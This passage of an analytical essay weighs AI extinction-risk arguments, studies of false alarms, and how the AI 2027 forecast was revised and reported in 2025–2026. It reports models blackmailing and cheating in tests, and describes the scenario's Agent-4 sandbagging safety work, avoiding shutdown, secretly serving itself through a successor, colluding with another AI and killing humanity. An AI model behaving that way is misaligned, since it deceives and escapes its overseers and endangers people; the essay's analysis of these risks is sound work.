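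Yudkowsky and Soares do offer examples, including models that blackmailed people in tests or regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, so the motives in these cases look more human than alien. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour by saying that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

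The first answer weakens the claim about alien goals more than it weakens the case for worry, since a very powerful system with a human blackmailer's motives would still be dangerous. The cookie comparison is also imperfect, because AI systems, unlike the colleague, are trained on millions of examples to produce whatever people rate as friendly, and they increasingly recognise when people are testing them. Friendly behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good motives in an AI system than in a colleague.

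Barnett and colleagues are right that good behaviour in tests is still some evidence of good goals. Suppose that a system would behave well in a set of tests 90% of the time if its goals were good and 60% of the time if it were hiding bad ones. If the two were equally likely at the start, good behaviour lowers the chance of hidden bad goals from 50% to 40%. Anyone who says that good behaviour proves nothing is ignoring that reduction, and such reductions would add up over many different tests.

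Researchers can also test the steps of the argument without waiting to see whether its conclusion comes true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an experiment can't use human extinction as its endpoint, and proposes measuring how long AI systems can operate on their own, how quickly people detect dangerous behaviour, and whether intervening works. Researchers could also estimate the chance that a society restores essential services after a particular disruption by AI. The results could support the harm claim or count against it, but researchers would still need assumptions about future systems to estimate the probability of extinction from them.

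That last step may not be possible yet. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need to include to test the arguments that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true. Each requirement makes the model considerably more complicated, so a useful one might be extremely hard to analyse. They conclude that the processes behind such a risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

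Jake Gold complains that nobody has a basis for Hubinger's 10%. If he is right, the complaint applies to very low and very high estimates alike. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar objection to superforecasters' estimates, because a good record of predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can predict an event without precedent.

The optimistic view also has an untested conclusion. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft today, is hard to control but can't take over the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fixes to fail once a system is powerful enough to resist them. Both sides can explain today's mostly helpful chatbots, but they disagree about whether corrections will keep working as systems get stronger, which researchers can observe. Someone who still holds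 the same view about harm after 2027 has passed uneventfully may be reasoning correctly. But if she also kept that view unchanged after years in which far more capable systems stayed honest and accepted correction, critics could fairly call it unfalsifiable.

### What false alarms do to people

When a predicted date passes, listeners may simply stop paying attention rather than work out what the miss shows, as the villagers did in the fable about the boy who cried wolf. *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. The second warning generally frightened them less.

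In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up", as he told Nautilus for its article *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably wrong.

The best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The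 result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. Because the study was observational, unmeasured differences between the areas may explain part of the result.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, assigned false alarms at random in a game. LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the game in detail. Students managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted when it froze cost $5,000. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, using different thresholds for different groups. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. After LeClerc excluded students who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night, 354 remained.

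| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights without advice to salt, out of 18 | Average trust (1–6) | Compliance (1 = same choices as without advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students who got the most false alarms trusted the advice least, a little under half a standard deviation below those who got the fewest. But fewer false alarms meant more freezing nights without a warning, and at the highest warning threshold, students' decisions matched the advice no more often than chance would explain. Among students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change their trust, their compliance or the quality of their decisions.

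Showing the probability helped much more. Among students with the 20% threshold, it improved the quality of decisions by about 0.9 standard deviations and compliance by about 0.6. A student who reads "salt the roads, 25% chance of freezing" isn't surprised when the night stays mild. But seeing a probability can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of freezing was roughly 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Someone who hears Evan Hubinger's 10% may likewise conclude there is a 90% chance everything will be fine and give the risk no more thought.

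Other studies find little or no effect of false alarms. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, University of Maryland researchers surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so most of these people must have lived through several. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* reports survey results that contradict the expectation that false alarms make people perceive less danger. According to a 1991 analysis that LeClerc cites, most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* lists some driving-simulator studies in which false collision warnings made drivers less responsive and others in which they made no difference.

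Surveys record what people say they do, and people who ignored a warning and died can't answer them, so the tornado deaths deserve more weight. False alarms probably reduce trust modestly, sometimes with fatal results, but they rarely destroy it. Carnation is an extreme case because the siren was wrong every time.

### A danger that can happen only once

Warnings of human extinction resemble Carnation's siren in that respect. People under a tornado warning sometimes see the next town destroyed, which reminds them why the warnings exist, but nobody can have a similar experience of extinction. Anyone alive to count the extinction warnings will find that all of them have been false so far, whether or not the danger is real. Experience is therefore a worse guide to extinction than to weather, and it always encourages complacency.

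A good warning system for a very large loss would also produce frequent false alarms. In the road-salting game, the best threshold was 20%, because salting cost a fifth as much as the penalty. Advice at that threshold was wrong 64% of the time, but no other rule based on the same forecasts would have saved more money on average. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, people should take it when the probability of that loss is 1%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster warned of ten disasters, each with a 10% chance, an average of nine would not happen, and critics could cite those against her.

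In other ways the comparison makes the problem look worse than it is. A siren is either right or wrong within the hour, while most warnings about AI have no clear deadline, and few members of the public will remember which researcher gave which year. Smaller failures can also do for AI what a tornado in the next town does for weather warnings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could point to a real event. (A sceptic could point to the same event and note that nobody died.)

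The response to a warning also differs. A family can shelter in a basement for twenty minutes without asking anyone's permission, but slowing AI development requires governments to act and costs much more. Officials' opponents will keep a list of failed dates and read it out at hearings, and the list doesn't have to be accurate, as Trump's post about global warming showed. A missed date may therefore do more damage in a legislature than among the general public, but the studies of tornadoes and icy roads can't show how much more.

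Volcanoes are a closer comparison, since eruptions are rare and an evacuation can empty whole towns for months. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act, but missing an eruption can severely damage trust in the institutions responsible. People later judged that the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean was justified, although no major eruption followed. Failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

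Volcanologists have a reason to risk a false alarm, because people will blame them if they fail to warn of an eruption. Nobody would survive human extinction to blame AI researchers for failing to warn of it, whereas a researcher who warns too early can face criticism for the rest of her career. Fear for their reputations therefore pushes researchers towards saying too little about extinction, though not about smaller AI disasters, because people would survive to blame them. The prospect of attention and money can push researchers the other way, as critics who call the warnings advertising would point out.

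The same analysis of volcanoes suggests presenting warnings as levels of danger instead of predictions of an eruption, much as fire services rate the danger of forest fires. A "high" rating isn't wrong just because a week passes without a fire. But it would be useless if it stayed the same every day for twenty years, and a permanent warning about AI would have the same defect. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing, with each level, the test results that would make them lower it.

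## How one dated forecast was reported, 2025 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's group released AI 2027 on April 3, 2025, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The group moved its forecasts later over the next nine months, then earlier again during 2026. Because it published nearly every change, we can compare what the forecasters believed with what newspapers and politicians took from their forecasts.

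### The story and its timetable

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, which narrows the gap between the two countries. By September, 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 make a year's progress in AI methods every week.

The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains Agent-4. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it distinguishes honest answers from merely convincing ones only in narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore develops goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and it treats honesty as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain's researchers notice that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety work when someone adds random noise to them, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly.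 An insider leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because China is only two months behind.

Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and reaches a secret compromise with China's AI, which also has its own goals, and together they fill much of the world with robot factories. In mid-2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down, returns to a system whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, although a small committee holds enormous power.

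In the podcast interview AXRP *50* (2026), Lifland said the group tried to write a happier ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not find one with believable international politics. That difficulty is about lead time and would be the same in a story set in 2035.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, gives separate dates for milestones that news reports later conflated. In its timetable, a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human, arrives in March 2027. A superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the mental work in AI research, follows in August. Superintelligence arrives in December, and human extinction comes two and a half years later.

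### Why the title has that year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Coauthor Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities. Another reason was that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, Lifland told AXRP.

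Other forecasters who contributed expected later dates. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published these medians for the superhuman coder alongside the scenario:

| Forecaster | Median | Range with an 80% chance of containing the date |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

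All three ranges extend much further after the median than before it. FutureSearch gave some reasons for its later date in *superhuman coding in ai 2027 not so fast*. Real software projects require people to choose what to try first, divide the work and fit the pieces together, and a system that writes excellent code may still be poor at all three.

The scenario itself also warns that the change from capable coding agents to superintelligence could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. Kokotajlo wrote in his launch note, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, "We are highly uncertain, of course". Lifland thought the goals the story gives its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

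Still, the text was easy to misread. It describes the events of 2027 as "roughly our median guess", which refers to how quickly one milestone follows another, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean the year. The group did not add a plain statement about the single most likely year to the foreword until November 22, 2025.

### Later dates, and what people made of them

For the forecasts in the next table, the group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The medians come from a history that AI Futures Project published in January 2026:

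| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its graph, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's median had moved much further in earlier years, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022.

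Kokotajlo changed his forecast in August, after a conversation about timelines with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. GPT-5 came out the same month, and Sacks and Krishnan took it as proof that people worried about AI risk were wrong. Both sides were reacting to slower progress than they had heard predicted, Kokotajlo by moving his date about a year and a half and Sacks by dismissing the danger.

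Sacks also made an argument that was not about dates. He pointed out that the leading companies' models had similar scores, whereas in stories about a rapid takeoff one company leaves the others far behind. If no company can pull ahead, no single AI can easily take over. But in AI 2027 the other American companies are only three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is so close. Similar scores in 2025, before AI had automated research anywhere, are about as consistent with AI 2027 as with Sacks's argument.

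In November, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his forecast was now "around 2030". Krishnan and Gary Marcus criticised the scenario's title that month. Their criticism was fair as a complaint about how the group communicated, but it had no bearing on what AGI would do.

Some sceptics argued against a position that nobody on the AI 2027 team held. In the discussion around *my ai predictions for 2027*, one sceptic imagined gloating over eggnog at Christmas 2027 about having been right. Someone, apparently from the team, replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027 and asked for the sceptic's own median.

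### The headlines of January 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released on December 31, 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Several publications reported the change. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The Independent wrote of a "doom timeline", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

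On January 27, AI Futures Project published a list of errors in these reports and one by the Washington Post. The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the group was confident about 2027. All the reports except Inc's had compared an old estimate of the most likely year with a newer figure of a different kind. They had also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's assumptions.

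The comparison of unlike figures did the most to exaggerate the change. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, a Japanese trade article, gives the website's dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Set beside Kokotajlo's medians, they look like this:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kind of figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario, April 2025 | Superintelligence | Close to a modal date | December 2027 |
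| The website, January 2026 | Superintelligence | One run of the model with Lifland's assumptions | July 2034 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 |

Kokotajlo's AGI median changed by about two and a half years, but a reader comparing December 2027 with July 2034 would naturally conclude that he had postponed his forecast by more than six and a half years.

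The website's date was not Lifland's forecast either. The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's abilities are growing. To find a median, the group runs the model many times with different combinations of inputs and takes the middle result. For the website's date, it ran the model once with every input set to its median, which can give quite a different answer. Lifland wrote that the model's output for AGI was about a year and a half later than his own median, which puts the model's output in mid-2036. In the single run, superintelligence, a harder milestone, arrived two years before that.

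Journalists had some excuse, because the group acknowledged that it had not displayed its new modal year or its old medians prominently. It then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions. 一色 reported that the new model put automated coding about four years later than before, which was within the group's own range of three to five years. The article also warned readers that the dates were representative values and not fixed.

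Other outlets retold the Guardian's story, and some made the change sound like a withdrawal of the warning. Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, from Croatia, says in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted humanity's destruction by 2027 and had now changed his mind. In the scenario, everyone is still alive at the end of 2027. A subheading adds that the forecast of destruction no longer stands, apparently because the new forecast gives no date for the end of humanity, a detail that also appears in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). But the new model was built to estimate when AI will reach certain abilities, so the lack of a date for extinction doesn't show whether its authors still feared it. They wrote that same month that superintelligence might come soon and that people should prepare for it.

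These retellings cover the route to catastrophe in a sentence or two. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* mentions that the superintelligence tricks world leaders, and that in one ending it kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers. (The scenario's date is mid-2030, which HotNews.ro reports correctly.) Those sentences leave out why the AI has goals that nobody gave it, and that people catch it misbehaving and vote to carry on. Both articles give more space to experts explaining why AGI may take longer, including Malcolm Murray, who spoke of the real world's "enormous inertia".

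Three retellings are weak evidence about the Guardian's own article, and even weaker evidence about the coverage as a whole. But the headlines of the four English-language articles that the group named fit the same pattern. All four mention the end of humanity and either a timeline or the time remaining, but none mentions how it would happen.

### A critic who examined the model

The most thorough criticism of the forecast came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who read the code behind it. Titotal asked whether the model gave any good reason to expect superhuman coders so soon, but did not challenge the story's account of dangerous goals.

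One of the group's two methods extended METR's measurements of time horizons. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate in March 2025 and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the doublings would also speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case the time needed for n doublings, in months, is:

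4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n becomes, the total never reaches 45 months. On this curve, AI can therefore complete tasks of any length by about December 2028. titotal objected that this is true however weak AI is at the start. The next table shows the effect, using Lifland's estimate that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years and leaving out the model's other adjustments:

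| Horizon at the start | Time to reach ten years if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Assuming that the first AI is 60 billion times worse delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the ordinary curve, but by only eight months on the accelerating one. When a Reddit user ran the full model with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

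A curve that gives absurd results in extreme cases can still be useful over a few years, so the reasons for choosing it matter. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited a recent acceleration, from a doubling time of seven months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months since 2024. The evidence for this acceleration came from few models, and it could have been a one-time gain. The 10% figure was among the most influential numbers in the model, yet the original version treated it as certain.

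Lifland read the critique before publication, agreed with parts of it and promised several corrections, but disagreed about method. He had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback. That revision moved its median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 by the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 by the other method. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and shifted the model's median by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

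By August 2026 the group had conceded more of the argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate, and that this can produce "vastly different predictions". They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Lifland was glad he had not fully trusted the first model, since his own median of 2030 looked better to him than the model's December 2028.

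### Grading their own predictions

The group had said that concrete predictions would let people check later who was right, and in February 2026 it published a review of its own predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable, were on schedule.

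The individual predictions varied considerably in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on a programming test rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to a rate of about $20 billion a year. Time horizons grew at almost exactly the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on an erroneous graph the group had shared.

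The 65% comes from averaging categories of predictions, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Second Thoughts made a more serious objection, that much of the score came from benchmarks and data centers. By the group's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, and this speed-up drives everything that happens in the scenario's 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed most of the shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. One reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which shows that customers value the products but is only indirect evidence about research.

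In August AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It also listed failures: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as it does in mid-2026 in the story, and public awareness of AI had not risen on the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The missing Chinese effort matters for the harm claim as well as the timetable, because in the story the committee keeps using Agent-4 out of fear of China. The rest of the grading provides little evidence about harm, since the AI does not begin plotting against its makers until 2027.

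### The dates move closer again

The group's 2026 updates mostly concern the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The medians moved as follows:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median for the automated coder |
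|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and therefore cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's near the middle of 2029 and reversing more than half of the delay that made news in January.

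The group described its August change as slight. Some of it may not reflect a change of mind, because the group decided that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Its members had not previously agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing it down. They still disagreed widely about the future, so a headline that gives one date for the whole group has to leave out someone's view. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070.

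The November forecast of 2027 was for another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their strict definition, would arrive before 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic had surprised the group. They calculated from it that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, a closely related measure, the speed-up of research, had been among the scenario's worst results. The group's model had failed again, this time by predicting too slow a change. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

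The new forecast also has weaknesses. The group wrote it quickly. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI's contribution would be far below 1.7, and much of the reason for the change would disappear. Several simpler extrapolations gave similar dates, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, but some of them relied on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.

### How the two changes made news

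The January coverage presented one man as having frightened the world and then changed his mind, while the November coverage was more about a whole field. Mother Jones asked whether the AI safety community was right to be "increasingly freaked out", and Nextgov/FCW put the headline "I was seriously wrong" on a report about forecasters who now expected superhuman AI sooner. By then the forecasts were less isolated, because the press had already reported METR's findings and the executives' calls for a slowdown. The group's own April update appeared on its blog under a title likely to attract only regular readers. These examples are too few to show that the press prefers to report forecast changes in one direction over the other.

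The January method of comparison would also have exaggerated the shortening. A reporter who compared the website's July 2034 with the "2027" from November could have reported that the forecast had moved seven years earlier in ten months. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about three years, from December 2030 to around the end of 2027.

In their November post, Lifland and colleagues connected the date to a way things could go wrong. They wrote that companies were not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals they intended, that using a system with the wrong goals to build its successors would leave people in a very bad position, and that China could probably steal the training method. The January headlines left readers with little to dispute except the year, whereas a reader can dispute each of these claims without having any opinion about 2027.

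AI 2027 also describes what may happen to people who give such warnings. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the AI safety community has become "the butt of jokes" by 2028 because the disasters it predicted have not occurred, and some members admit they were wrong. By then the AI has almost complete control and is waiting until it no longer needs people. A peaceful 2028 would therefore look much the same whether the warnings were right or wrong, and only a closer look at how the AI systems behave could show which.

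## Why argument settles on dates, and when dates matter

A headline has room for little beyond a predicted year, but guests on Lex Fridman's podcast talk for two or three hours, long enough to explain how AI might kill people as well as when. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed what those guests said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The latest version of their paper, *Why They Disagree* (September 29, 2026), reports that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree most often about causes, followed by forecasts.

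### What divides Fridman's guests

Koçak and her coauthors had language models summarise each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI and split the reasoning into conclusions and premises. They distinguish five kinds of premise: facts about the past or present, forecasts of what will happen, causal claims about what leads to what, definitions of what a word covers, and evaluations of something as good or bad. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

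This produced 209 conclusions on existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then looked for the premises that clashed and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

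One pair is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage the risk by improving AI gradually, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on seven points, three of which underlie the rest. The first is a forecast about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent. The third is a factual question about whether people's long record of countering the dangers of new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

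The next table covers the pairs on existential risk in which the models found clashing premises. Its last column instead covers every AI topic in the interviews.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements | Share that speakers left unstated, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 9.1% |
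| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| Definition | About 5% | About 4% | 39.7% |

Guests mostly accept each other's facts and values. Even the 25.7% share for forecasts overstates how much they disagree about dates, because a forecast here is any claim that something will happen, whether or not it gives a date. For example, LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will come gradually, after systems as smart as a cat, doesn't include a year. In the interviews about jobs, by comparison, forecasts make up 47.8% of the root disagreements.

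The table does give some support to people who start by disputing the forecast. Forecasts are 2.4 times as common among the roots as among the premises, while causal claims are only 1.4 times as common. Any single forecast is therefore more likely to be a sticking point than any single causal claim. Causal claims are the most common roots overall because guests make many more of them.

Some arguments on the two sides address different questions, so both could be right. Twelve of the pessimists argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pursue aims that leave no place for humans. Ten of the optimists make the timing objection that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

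### What speakers leave unsaid

Speakers state about 95% of their forecasts but leave about a third of their causal claims unstated. Suppose a guest tells a host, "AI will be smarter than us in ten years, so we are in danger." The guest has stated the forecast but left out the causal claim that people can't control something smarter than they are. A host who wants to object will probably ask "Why ten years?", because he has just heard those words.

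This may help explain why disputes about timing are more visible than disputes about mechanism. That is an inference, since Koçak and colleagues did not study how listeners respond, and the effect is probably modest. If guests leave out premises about existential risk as often as they do on other AI topics, their full reasoning contains 2.7 causal claims for every forecast, and listeners still hear 1.9.

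The method may also exaggerate the difference. The models infer unstated premises by working out what a speaker must believe for the argument to make sense, and the missing step between a fact and a conclusion will often be causal. Two doctoral students accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they checked whether the models had interpreted each guest correctly, not how the models classified disagreements between guests. All the interviews also come from one podcast that tends towards science and technology, and people from other backgrounds, such as clergy or trade unionists, might disagree much more about values.

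### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which people who disagreed about AI had to answer each other's arguments for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 participants in April and May 2023, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

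The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

The two groups also largely agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics, so arguing about whether powerful AI will exist this century would not have settled their disagreement about catastrophe. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of arrival gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, about 23% for the worried and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two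 questions may come from different people.

The two groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a year, the median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected powerful AI within decades but thought people would stay in charge for centuries afterwards. This fits Ajeya Cotra's view that the disagreement is mostly about timelines, provided that timelines include when AI has its effects and not only when AGI arrives.

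The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These estimates are much closer than those for extinction by 2100, partly because the question was broader, counting very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The sceptics also spread their estimate of the risk over the whole period, while the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100. The other main disagreements were about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

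The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the others less worried if it was no, but on average the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many other AI abilities and about AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, seemed even less useful.

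Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone who disagrees, and AI has advanced a great deal since the spring of 2023. But Koçak and her coauthors reached a similar result with an entirely different method. In both studies, people disagreed mostly about how AI will behave and what the consequences will be, and much less about what would be good or bad.

### Why dates get attention anyway

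One partial explanation is that people can check a date. The AI Futures Project could grade its predictions for 2025 once the year ended, but nobody can grade a prediction about how a superintelligence would treat people. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project doubted the value of long theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more. But people can also check the question about copying and shutdown, which concerns a mechanism rather than a date. Checkability therefore explains why people avoid long theoretical arguments better than it explains why they choose dates.

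Dates are also easier to compare than accounts of how an AI system acquires its goals. Anyone can see that 2035 is later than 2028, although the January coverage of AI 2027 showed how misleading such a comparison can be.

The limited space in headlines probably matters too. A typical argument in the Fridman interviews has five premises, and a headline can hold one or two. The sampled headlines about Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings mentioned dates more often than mechanisms, but over half mentioned neither. Editors may prefer dates to mechanisms, but prefer a striking phrase, such as one about gambling with our lives, to either.

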